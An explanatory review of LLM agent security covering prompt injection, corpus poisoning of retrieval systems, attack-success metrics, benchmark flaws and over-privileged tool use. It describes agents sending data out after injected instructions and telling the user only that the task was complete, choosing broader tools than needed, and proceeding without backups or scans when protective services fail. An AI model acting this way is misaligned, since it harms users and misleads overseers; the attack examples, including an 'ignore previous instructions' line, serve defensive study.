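# How domain grounding, tool access and human oversight affect the security of LLM agents

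## What constrained and unrestricted agents are, and how attacks on them are measured

An LLM agent is a large language model that works in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again until the task is finished. Companies and individuals use such agents to change bookings, answer customers, repair software and sort email. An agent with access to email can send the wrong message, and a stranger who gets text in front of the agent can sometimes control what it sends. In response, developers can narrow the data the agent reads, cut the tools it can call, or have a person approve its actions before they take effect. A constrained agent has at least one of these limits. An unrestricted agent has none, so it reads open sources such as the web, has general tools such as a browser or a shell (a program that runs typed commands),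 and acts without approval.

### The agent loop

Before a task starts, the developer gives the model a list of tools, with the purpose and arguments of each. The user then makes a request, and the model answers with text. That text may contain a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function with named arguments, such as sending an email with a given address and body. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application around the model reads the call, runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which then produces its next output. The loop normally ends when an output contains no tool call.

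Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first calls the shell to run the tests, and three fail. It then reads the source file and the test file. On the third turn, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix in a plain sentence.

The result of each tool call is added to the same text as the user's request, so an email body or a web page reaches the model in much the same form as an instruction. But ordinary code runs between the model's proposed call and its execution, and that code can refuse the call regardless of what the model has read. Shaw (2026) calls this stage the chokepoint in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*.

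### Two agents and three settings

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) divides agents by the scope of their work. A domain-specific agent has a fixed range of tasks and only the tools those tasks need. The paper's standard example is an airline support agent from the test suite in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). The agent works on a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, with six tools that read and six that write. It cannot browse the internet or run code.

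A general-purpose agent takes on open-ended tasks with broadly useful tools. Hong and colleagues put command-line agents such as Claude Code and OpenClaw in this class. Claude Code can read, edit and search files, fetch web pages and run shell commands. Its list of built-in tools is fairly short, but it can do far more than the airline's twelve tools allow, because a shell can start nearly any program on the machine.

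These two agents differ in several ways at once, which makes them a poor experiment. It helps to separate three settings:

- Grounding: which retrieved documents or records the agent receives as the basis for its answers and actions.
- Tool access: which tools the agent can call at a given step (its tool menu), and with what arguments.
- Oversight: which actions wait for approval, and from whom.

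A developer can set domain grounding, tool access and human oversight separately. Claude Code with approval required for every call has strict oversight but few limits on data or tools, since it still has the web and the shell. An airline agent can have narrow data and few tools but issue refunds without an employee checking them first. In their survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a finer division into seven dimensions, including input trust, tools and actions. They treat the dimensions as conceptually independent but note that implementations can tie them together. For example, adding a tool that fetches web pages expands both the agent's tools and the data it can read.

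### Prompt injection, the confused deputy and least privilege

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent follows as an instruction, although its user or operator did not write it as one. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. Security researchers call this indirect injection because the attacker leaves text where the system will read it, rather than addressing the system. In direct injection, the attacker gets text into the agent's own prompt.

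The same trick can have wider effects when the agent has tools. Shaw describes a user who asks an agent to open a checklist for new vendors and confirm that each vendor is in the database. The checklist contains a comment, invisible to a human reader, claiming that compliance rules have changed and that the agent must first email the vendors' bank details to an outside address. A susceptible agent sends the email, and the user sees a completed checklist.

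Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into fields meant for data. The proper fix is parameterised queries, which keep the database from ever reading a value as a command. David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in division between instructions and data.

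Forbidding agents to follow any instructions they find in the material they read would not work. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents need some of those instructions. An agent learns to use a tool from the tool's documentation, and an agent summarising one bug report may rightly open a second report on which the first depends. In the paper's account, whether an instruction is an attack depends on where it came from and how far it changes the task.

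An attacker does damage by using authority that the agent has and the attacker lacks. In computer security, a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority is called a confused deputy. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a computing company. Its compiler saved usage statistics in the compiler's own directory, so the operating system let the compiler write any file there, including the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it could not distinguish writes for its own statistics from writes the user requested. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises assuming that a successful injection can do whatever an attacker with direct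 access to the agent's tools could do.

Hardy's compiler had permission to write every file, though it needed to write only one. This broke the principle of least privilege, which was already well known. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed it as one of eight design principles, under which every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their paper is the usual reference, though Saltzer had credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (1973). Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the principle was that it limits the damage from an accident or error, so it covered more than attackers from the start.

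Least privilege is harder to apply to agents. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to post a comment on issue 745 saying that the work is done. The issue is in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Least privilege here means access to that issue, the right to write in its comment box, and nothing else in the user's session. Nobody could have written that policy before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change again, and by then the agent's context may hold text from strangers.

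### Outside attacks and overreach

An agent can also do harm with no attacker present. Hong and colleagues found that the airline agent could cancel a flight the customer had already flown. The airline's policy forbids this, but the rule appeared only in the agent's instructions, and the cancellation tool accepted the call. They follow the usual terminology, in which security deals with adversaries and safety with accidents and faults. The distinction depends on what caused the harm, not on which rule was broken. If refunds above $50 require approval, that requirement can fail because a fraudster planted a message, which is a security failure, or because the model misjudged a request, which is a safety failure.

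Defences do not always cover both. A filter that looks for planted instructions does not help when the agent oversteps by itself, whereas a cancellation tool that rejects calls for departed flights works whether or not the agent was attacked. For the same reason, a low rate of successful injections is weak evidence of how often an agent will exceed its task unprompted.

### Attack success rate and utility

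Most experiments on outside attacks report two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes. Suppose testers give four agents 100 attacks and 100 legitimate tasks each, with these invented results:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
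| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 |
| No protection | 40 | 90 |
| Moderate limits | 4 | 86 |
| Severe limits | 2 | 35 |

An agent that refuses everything scores best on attack success rate alone, and an agent with no protection scores best on utility alone. The last two rows show a more realistic choice, where going from moderate to severe limits stops two more attacks in a hundred but loses 51 tasks. That might be worth it for an agent that moves large sums, but it would make no sense for one that drafts meeting notes.

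The attack success rate is also a rate per attempt. An attacker with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks an agent solves when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it still solves the user's task, with no harmful side effects. The third is the attack success rate. An agent that halts whenever it meets suspicious text can do well on benign utility and attack success rate, but it scores poorly on utility under attack because anyone who can send it an email can stop its work.

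### Three test suites

AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The first version has 97 user tasks and 74 tools. It pairs each user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, for a total of 629 security cases. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill while planted text instructs it to send the attacker as much money as possible. Fixed checks on the final state of the simulated accounts determine whether the user's task and the attack succeeded, because the same injection might also manipulate a language model acting as judge. The suite has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

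*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is a simpler test that combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Thirty of the attacker instructions are meant to cause direct harm, such as unlocking a door or transferring money, and 32 are meant to steal data. In one case, the user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review contains an instruction to book an appointment. The test assumes that the agent has already fetched the text containing the attack and measures what it does next. A direct-harm attack succeeds if the agent calls the harmful tool, while data theft succeeds only if the agent both fetches the private data and sends it out. Opening the attack with an order to ignore all previous instructions raised the success rate against an agent built on GPT-4 from 24% to 47%. These results are for 2024 models and do not indicate how current ones would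 perform.

τ²-bench has no attacker at all. It tests support agents for an airline (50 tasks), a shop (115) and a telecom company (114). Another language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy to obey. In the airline and shop tasks a run counts as a success if the database ends in the right state and the agent has told the customer what the customer needed to know, as *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes the scoring. The suite measures utility, and it catches some overreach along the way, since a wrongly cancelled flight leaves the database in the wrong state.

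### Where the numbers mislead

Like an agent that refuses everything, a weak agent can appear secure because it fails at the attacker's task. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack, and suggested that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection has worked. *AutoDojo* (2026), which builds on AgentDojo, left out the workspace setting because its long documents overwhelmed the agents under test. In 52.9% of the workspace cases, the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's, and a naive count would treat each of these failures as a resisted attack. In an extreme case, Shaw found that a small model could not produce a valid tool call on any of ten trivial tasks, and reported its security as unmeasurable.

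Defences can produce the same effect. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested nine defences on longer tasks in which some third-party text is helpful and the agent should follow it. Some had kept attack success near zero on AgentDojo with almost no loss of utility. On the new tasks, most of the defences blocked far too much, and filters meant to detect injected text reduced utility to near zero.

The definition of a successful attack matters just as much. Shaw audited one benchmark that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, regardless of the arguments. If the user's task and the attacker's both need a database query, an agent that ignores the attacker and does the user's task counts as compromised. When Shaw scored the same 258 recorded runs both ways, the attack success rate was 21.7% by tool name and 1.2% by arguments. The benchmark had also failed to deliver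 39 of its 43 planted texts to the agents. After Shaw fixed both faults, the attack success rate for one small open model fell from the published 62.8% to zero, although the model read the planted text in 41 of the 43 cases.

Refusals can also be hard to classify. Another benchmark, ASB, counts an attack as successful if the agent calls the harmful tool, even if the agent also refuses. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) found such refusals in 5–28% of scored successes. If the call itself does the damage, as with a bank transfer, it seems right to count the attack as successful regardless of the refusal.

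Small samples and fixed attacks limit even careful results. With no defence, one of Shaw's 43 attacks (2.3%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate from 0.4% to 12.1%. The attacks were also static, meaning nobody had tuned them against the system under test. Shaw warns against reading the result as robustness because, in earlier work, attacks designed around eight defences broke them more than half the time. In the one attack that succeeded, the agent sent the data out and told the user only that the task was complete.

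## Grounding an agent in domain data

The airline agent in τ²-bench looks up a customer's reservation before it changes anything. Most business agents also fetch records or documents and act on what they find. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step picks the documents and a program adds them to the model's context.

Restricting an agent to domain documents might improve security by keeping outsiders' text away from the agent and by preventing mistakes. Outsiders cannot edit a company's refund policy as easily as they can publish a web page, and an agent that can read the policy does not have to guess what it says. There is fair evidence that retrieval improves accuracy, but whether it keeps outsiders' text out depends on who can write to the documents. Even without an attacker, retrieval also makes many models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

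### How retrieval works

Before any request arrives, a program splits the documents into passages and runs each one through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the program stores the lists as an index. When a request arrives, the program converts it with the same embedding model, scores every passage by its similarity to the request, and inserts the few highest-scoring passages into the context next to the request. The language model then writes its answer or next tool call from the combined text.

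Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, describe a small example. Their system commands simulated drones, ground vehicles and a robot that guard the gates of a military site, and its knowledge base holds 60 rules. The embedding model turns each rule into a vector of 768 numbers, scaled to length one, so the similarity between a command q and a rule r is the dot product of their vectors:

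sim(q, r) = e_q · e_r

Two identical texts would score 1. The system passes the three highest-scoring rules to the language model. For the command "Secure all the gates", a rule to keep at least one unit at every gate scored 0.8315, and a rule about checking the other gates after an incident scored 0.8215. Because these scores differ by only 0.01, a small change in wording can reorder the list.

Other systems search by keyword or look up a record by its number. An agent can also write its own queries and search several times. A similarity ranking measures how well a passage matches the request, but it doesn't show whether the passage is true or who wrote it.

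### What the right records do for accuracy

Security teams receive more alerts than they can investigate, and most are false. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) tested whether language models could handle the first stage of an investigation. The test alert contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour". The evidence was half an hour of web server logs from either an attack (scanning, password guessing and an attempted break-in) or a quiet period.

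In the baseline, the model read the alert and a summary of the network logs, then gave a verdict. The alternative workflow used three separate calls to the same model. In the first call, the model chose up to four prepared database queries, could add one of its own, and had to include a keyword search of the plain-text logs. In the second, it summarised the results. In the third, it returned a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or sent the case back for one more round.

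None of the four models identified the attack in the baseline, according to Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow*. With the workflow, they identified it in 93% of runs on average, and GPT-5-mini did so in all 100 of its runs. But GPT-5-mini labeled every quiet period "uncertain", so a person would still have to review every false alarm.

This study measured the investigating model's accuracy but did not test the model against attacks. It covered one attack scenario in one dataset, with an invented alert. The workflow added records, query tools and a division of the work into steps together, so the results don't show whether the records alone caused the improvement.

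Domain data such as these logs can still contain text written by strangers. When a login fails, a server may record whatever username the visitor typed. An attacker who expects a language model to read the log could enter an instruction as the username. Eilertsen and colleagues did not test this attack.

Access to outside sources also improved accuracy in simpler tests. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, gave a small LLaMA model questions with known reference documents, and another model scored its answers from 1 to 5. Access to Wikipedia raised the average score from 2.15 to 2.95 on questions about Wikipedia articles. Access to the web raised it from 3.30 to as much as 3.68 on questions about web pages.

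### How retrieval weakens refusals

Yu and colleagues mainly wanted to know what retrieval does to a model's safety training. They compared no retrieval, retrieval from Wikipedia, and search on the open web, for which they built two agents with different software frameworks (Agno and AutoGen). The models were Qwen2.5-3B, LLaMA3.2-3B, Gemma3-4B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini. Two of the four test sets probed social stereotypes and two asked for harmful help. Averaging the published results over the five models and the relevant tests gives this picture:

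| Access | Requests refused | Bias score (5 = least biased) | Safety score (5 = safest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No retrieval | 87% | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Wikipedia | 66% | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Open web (Agno) | 63% | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Open web (AutoGen) | 64% | 3.0 | 4.2 |

In these averages, nearly all of the decline in refusals comes with Wikipedia, and the open web adds only two or three points, although Yu and colleagues describe a decline that continues as access broadens. In some cases the web agent did better. On one bias test, Gemma refused 63% of requests with Wikipedia and 71% with the Agno web agent.

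A single Wikipedia document caused most of the drop in a LLaMA agent's refusals, and four rounds of searching with ten documents each lowered them only slightly further. Better search did not restore the lost refusals. Instructions to consider ethics before searching and to check the answer afterwards raised the average refusal rate to between 72% and 77%, recovering roughly half of the loss. On 250 harmless prompts, web access made no significant difference to safety scores.

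These tests show that a model which refuses a harmful request on its own may comply after a search. The request came from the user and nobody tampered with the documents, so the results don't concern prompt injection or an agent exceeding its task. Four of the five models were very small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the models that companies use for agents. Earlier work found a similar pattern with a carefully chosen corpus. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) as showing that a safe model and safe documents can together produce unsafe answers.

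One possible explanation is that documents lead the model to focus on summarising material rather than judging the request. Another is that the agent's instructions to search and answer compete with its safety training. Yu and colleagues could not separate the two because their agents received the new text and new instructions together.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, did separate the text from the act of fetching it. They collected 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests and sorted them by stance, from pages that argue against the act to pages that help with it. Eight open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, answered the requests under four conditions. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance):

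| Condition | Average harm score |
| --- | --- |
| No page | 1.80 |
| Page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Page fetched by the agent as part of the harmful request | 2.66 |
| Page fetched in an earlier, harmless turn | 2.44 |

The share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% when the agent fetched one. About three quarters of this increase came from simply having the page in the context. Fetching it for the harmful request raised the share somewhat further, perhaps because the model had already started on the task.

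Safety-oriented pages also raised compliance. The average score was 2.25 with pages that argued against the harmful act, 25% higher than with no page. Scores rose in seven of the eight models, and the increase was statistically reliable in five. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, refused to write a bomb threat but wrote a detailed one after reading a fire warden's page about evacuation and incident reporting.

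The harmful details in such answers were often not on the page, so the model must have supplied them. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a page on the topic brings out what the model already knows about it. Two further results support this. Masking the topic's keywords restored the refusals, and with pages on unrelated topics, the average harm score was 1.72, about the same as with no page.

The effect was much smaller in some commercial models. Pages opposing the harmful act raised the score by 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, which refused almost everything without retrieval. The increase was 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini Flash models. A developer using a model with strong safety training therefore faces less risk from this effect, but still has reason to measure refusals with retrieval switched on.

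Neither filtering the pages nor summarising them solved the problem. Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe text, flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly helped with the harmful act. When it saw the request and the page together, it caught 86.1% of harmful pairs and wrongly flagged none of 488 harmless ones. But it caught only 35.0% when the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral one to summarise the same page, which shows that it was responding mostly to the request. Replacing each page with a summary still left the harm score 0.58 points above the score with no retrieval.

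The effect of topic suggests that an agent's domain matters. An airline's refund rules have little in common with the requests a malicious user might make, so they probably have an effect similar to that of the unrelated pages. A hospital's drug database or a bank's fraud manual overlaps with such requests far more. This is an extrapolation from web pages, since Nawal and colleagues did not test company documents.

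### Who can write to the corpus

Corpus poisoning means placing false or malicious text in the documents an agent retrieves from. The attacker needs a way to add or change a document, but does not need to access the model or interact with the agent. Adding or changing a document can be as easy as posting on a public website or as hard as breaking into a company's database. The planted text then has to rank high enough for the search to return it and be convincing enough for the model to use it.

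*PoisonedRAG*, by Zou, Geng, Wang and Jia, set the pattern for this research in 2024. The attacker picked a question and a wrong answer, then added five texts to the corpus. According to a summary by Solanki and colleagues, the system gave the chosen answer about 90% of the time. Xu and colleagues report 97% for one dataset. Work from 2026 has moved to specialised corpora and to attackers who can add only one document.

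Agents that look for software vulnerabilities often read public write-ups on blogs and code-sharing sites, where anyone can post. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) assumed an attacker who could only publish such write-ups. They wrote plausible but false ones, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each, and tested them in a private copy of a write-up library, alongside 8,651 others. They counted a false claim as adopted when the agent's plan depended on it.

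Claude Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about three old, well-documented vulnerabilities, including Log4Shell, but adopted false claims about seven of eight vulnerabilities disclosed after its training data ended. The exception was a flaw in the Redis database, where the model's knowledge of the software was enough for it to reject a claim that an earlier model had accepted. Adopting a false claim led some agents to dismiss a real vulnerability and others to pursue a method that could not work.

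Park and colleagues attribute the pattern to what an agent can check. Agents reliably rejected claims that contradicted the source code in front of them. If the code did not settle the question, the result depended on what the model had learned in training. Claims about software the agent could not inspect, such as the inner workings of an outside library, succeeded against every model tested. None of the agents checked the exact software version or ran a test to find out.

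The test conditions favoured the attacker. In some tests, the researchers gave the false write-up directly to the agent, and in others they removed competing correct write-ups. The adoption rates therefore measure how often an agent accepts a false account when it has no other, a situation that is most likely in the days after a vulnerability becomes public. The false write-ups also contained no instructions to the agent, so a prompt-injection filter would not detect them.

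Solanki and colleagues gave their attacker much more access. The attacker knew the embedding model and the rules' three categories, and could add rules directly to the base of 60 rules, for example through a compromised supplier, but could not edit existing rules or see the operators' commands. One added rule still reached the language model for 17 of 20 commands. In the gates example, it scored 0.8436 and ranked first. When the attacker added five rules, they filled an average of 2.65 of the three available places.

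That experiment measured retrieval, so it shows that the false rule reached the model but not how often the drones and vehicles then did the wrong thing.

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five kinds of attack on eight models, using 300 public-knowledge questions. The attacker could add one document of at most 100 words and could not see the search system, the model or the other documents. The attacks succeeded 25% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, the attack and the dataset. Newer models were not reliably safer. The highest success rate on any dataset was 67% against GPT-4o, 99% against GPT-5.2 and 91% against GPT-5.5.

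These were question-answering systems, which took no actions, and the attacker knew the question in advance. The scoring could also overstate the attack's success, because it counted any response that contained the wrong answer, even one that mentioned it only to reject it.

### Defences against poisoned documents

The simplest defence is to tell the agent to separate what it can check from what it cannot. Park and colleagues tried this on five challenges in which the agent had always adopted the false claim. Adoption fell to zero in four and close to zero in the fifth. The agent marked the claim as unverified and went back to the source code. When the agent has no source code or other evidence to check, the instruction can make it more cautious but cannot supply the right answer. Retrieving several sources has a similar limit, since it helped only when a correct document was available.

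Other defences try to remove or outweigh the poisoned text. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, compared five of them, including their own, with three kinds of poisoned document mixed together:

- RobustRAG answers from each passage separately and then combines the answers, much like a vote.
- InstructRAG asks the model to explain which passages are useful and which are misleading.
- Astute RAG has the model compare the passages with its own knowledge.
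- TrustRAG removes clusters of suspiciously similar passages, then compares the rest with the model's knowledge.
- ShieldRAG drafts an answer from each passage and searches again for evidence about each draft, leaving out the documents it started from. It weighs the new evidence together with the model's own knowledge.

The search returned five passages per question. These are averages over three sets of 100 questions, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model:

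| Defence | Correct answers, clean corpus | Attack success, one poisoned document | Attack success, five poisoned documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74% | 25% | 73% |
| RobustRAG | 58% | 17% | 66% |
| InstructRAG | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| Astute RAG | 77% | 7% | 29% |
| TrustRAG | 73% | 7% | 16% |
| ShieldRAG | 80% | 6% | 10% |

RobustRAG gives little protection in the last column because voting works only while clean passages outnumber poisoned ones. It also lowered accuracy on a clean corpus by 16 points. ShieldRAG did best both against poisoning and on a clean corpus, but with five poisoned documents it answered 71% of questions correctly, while the same model with no documents answered 73%.

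The strongest defences in the table would probably perform worse on a domain agent's private records than on the test questions. They use the model's own knowledge to spot false documents, and the questions concern public facts, many of which the model learned in training. When Wei and colleagues removed the model's stated knowledge from ShieldRAG, attack success on one dataset rose from 5% to 14%. A model does not learn a particular customer's reservation or a company's current refund limit in training, so it cannot use that knowledge to check a document about them.

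The results also vary a great deal between models. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that, with a single poisoned document and Astute RAG as the defense, every attack on GPT-5.2 succeeded between 4% and 12% of the time, but one attack on Mistral-7B still succeeded 86% of the time on one dataset. With RobustRAG, success rates ranged from 3% to 44% across the models and attacks they tried.

A structured corpus allows a more specific filter. Solanki and colleagues noticed that their planted rules mixed vocabulary from all three categories to match many commands, whereas a genuine rule resembles the others in its own category. Their filter combines a general anomaly detector with a check for rules that are about equally close to all three categories. It caught all 24 planted rules, flagged none of the 60 genuine ones, and added 7 milliseconds per mission.

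This perfect score deserves some caution. The researchers set the threshold in the gap they had observed between genuine and planted rules, then reported results on those same rules. They did not test the filter against an attacker who knows about it and writes a rule that fits one category. To score the experiment, they compared the retrieved rules with a clean copy of the knowledge base. An operator with such a copy could make the same comparison instead of using the filter, and a person could review every change to a knowledge base of only 60 rules.

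There has been little research on controls of this kind, which act before a document enters the corpus or trace bad answers back to the document. Xu and colleagues reviewed 135 papers and found 42 attacks that start by planting text in the corpus, but only four defences that act at that stage. Few of the defences had been tested against an attacker who knew how they worked.

### When a curated corpus is safer than the open web

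A curated corpus is safer than the open web if outsiders cannot write to it and someone checks each change, because the possible attackers are then a few employees and suppliers rather than anyone with a website. An agent that applies a refund policy loses almost nothing by being limited to such a corpus, because it needs only the policy. However, none of the experiments above tested the same planted text in both settings, so they do not show how much safer a curated corpus is.

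Curation limits an agent more when it needs recent information. Park and colleagues say that restricting an agent to well-established sources is often the strongest practical defence. This works for Log4Shell, which many reliable sources describe. But trusted sources may not yet cover a vulnerability announced yesterday, and an agent confined to them would be of little use. Limiting an agent to trusted sources is also one of the options in Meta's rule for designing agents, which a later section covers.

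Outsiders can add text to many internal collections that seem closed. Company search systems may index support tickets, uploaded files, shared wikis and material imported from other firms. Where tickets are indexed, a customer can add to the corpus by filing one. If the developer has labelled the whole collection as trusted, that ticket is trusted as much as the refund policy. The developer could at least preserve the distinction by keeping tickets and policies in separate indexes and telling the agent which one each passage came from.

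Trust in internal documents can also make a successful attack worse. An agent can compare a false web page with other pages on the same subject, but a company may have only one document on a given procedure. If someone changes that document, the agent has nothing to compare it with, and Park and colleagues saw false claims succeed consistently under that condition. The changed document may then affect every user whose request retrieves it until someone notices.

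True documents can also mislead an agent. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave search agents true documents that answered a slightly different question from the one asked. An agent asked for the official winner of an award, for instance, might find a page about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake, and give that title. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across 12 combinations of model and test. The largest fall was from 69.3% to 52.0%, for Tongyi DeepResearch. However, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 43.0% to 52.3% on one test, apparently because it used some of the extra documents as clues.

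Zhang and colleagues present this as a possible attack, but it could easily happen by accident in a well-kept company archive. Last year's refund policy and another country's policy are both genuine documents, so a check for truth or authorship would pass them, and an agent that applies either one may pay out money it should not. Telling GPT-5 mini to track the exact conditions of the question and state what each document supports reduced its adoption of the neighbouring answer from 20.7% to 14.3%. For policies, a developer can do better by removing superseded versions from the index and filtering by date and country before the similarity search.

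## What agents do with more tools than a task needs

An agent that retrieves last year's refund policy may give a customer the wrong answer, but it can pay out money only if it also has a refund tool. An agent's tools limit what it can do when it is mistaken or hijacked, but the number of tools is a poor measure of that limit.

### Why the number of tools is a poor measure

In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compared the source code of eleven agent systems, most of which write software. The number of built-in tools ranged from one to more than 109. The system with one tool, Mini-SWE-Agent, runs any shell command the model writes. Unless the operator isolates the system, it can delete files, install programs and contact other machines. The airline agent from τ²-bench has twelve tools and can do none of these things.

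The count also depends on how the developer packages the tools. A system called Hermes replaces added tools with three general ones, which search for a tool, describe it and call it, when the descriptions of the added tools would fill more than a tenth of the model's context. An experimental mode in another system, OpenCode, offers a single tool that runs scripts, which can call any tool in the catalogue. Both methods shorten the model's list of tools without reducing what it can do.

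What each tool is allowed to do (its privilege) and how the tools combine matter more than how many there are. An agent with three ordinary tools can leak private data if one reads text from strangers, another reads private records and a third sends data out. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) demonstrated this with a weather service and a bank connection, both attached to an assistant through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. The weather service could not query the bank itself, but it could obtain the banking data by instructing the assistant to query the bank.

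Checking each server separately would miss the risk that comes from combining their tools. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. It found 121 with a tool that takes in outside content, 149 with one that reads private data and 89 with one that can send data over the network. At most 89 servers could therefore have all three kinds of tool, but a user can easily combine them by installing two or three servers.

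### Choosing a stronger tool than necessary

Spare tools would matter less if agents didn't use them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, with no attacker involved. In its introductory example, a user asks about a calendar. One tool can read only the calendar, while another can open the whole workspace, including email and files. Both can answer the question, but an error with the second can do much more damage.

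The definition compares the tool the agent picks with the ones it has not yet tried. Let U be the set of untried tools that could complete the task, and let p(t) be the privilege of tool t. Choosing tool h is over-privileged if

there is a tool l in U with p(l) < p(h).

The test has 544 scenarios, each with six simulated tools, three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six can finish the task alone. The agent gets five turns, and calls to the lower-privilege tools can return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a dropped connection. The over-privileged use rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses a higher-privilege tool before it has tried all three lower-privilege ones.

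Across eleven models, the rate ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 also stayed below 10%, but six models exceeded 30%. Most models were especially likely to use administrator access or skip a validation step. They were least likely to choose a tool that affected more users or systems than the task required.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reduce over-privileged tool use. After such training, a Qwen2.5-7B agent's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged use rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This may be because nothing in these scenarios looks harmful, since the user wants something legitimate and the agent has permission to use all six tools. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, bringing Qwen3-8B's rate down to 27.0% with little effect on its general test scores.

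*FORTIS* (2026) found the same tendency in tasks involving email, online shopping and files. It also tested how agents choose a skill (a packaged set of instructions for a type of job), which they do before choosing a tool. It found that agents often picked skills and tools that were too broad.

Yang and colleagues made the six tools interchangeable so that agents would have no good reason to choose a more powerful one. Real tools overlap only partly, and an agent may have good reason to think a narrower tool can't do the task. The rates are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often a deployed agent will choose a more powerful tool than it needs.

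### What happens when a tool fails

Much of the overreach in this test was a reaction to errors. GPT-5.2 picked a higher-privilege tool first in only 5 of the 544 scenarios. It did so in 13 after trying one lower-privilege tool, and in 35 after trying two.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios and added a version in which every tool worked the first time. Without failures, Qwen3-8B used a higher-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with an over-privileged use rate of 56.6% with failures. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1% and 63.4%. A test in which every tool worked would have missed most of the over-privileged tool use by these two models. They ran this comparison only on small models, so the result may not hold for the larger ones.

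An agent can also respond to a failure by dropping a safeguard. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models tasks that required them to back up a file before changing it, scan a document before uploading it, or validate their access before querying a database. If the scanner is down, an agent can wait, find another scanner, or upload the document unscanned. The researchers judged each run by the actual files, uploads and queries, not by what the agent said it had done.

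When the protective service was made to fail, agents continued without the protection in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%). When faults were placed at random, they did so in 9 of 247 (3.6%), partly because random faults hit the protective step less often. The agent still finished the task in 39 of these 50 unprotected runs, so a test that measured only utility would have counted those 39 as successes.

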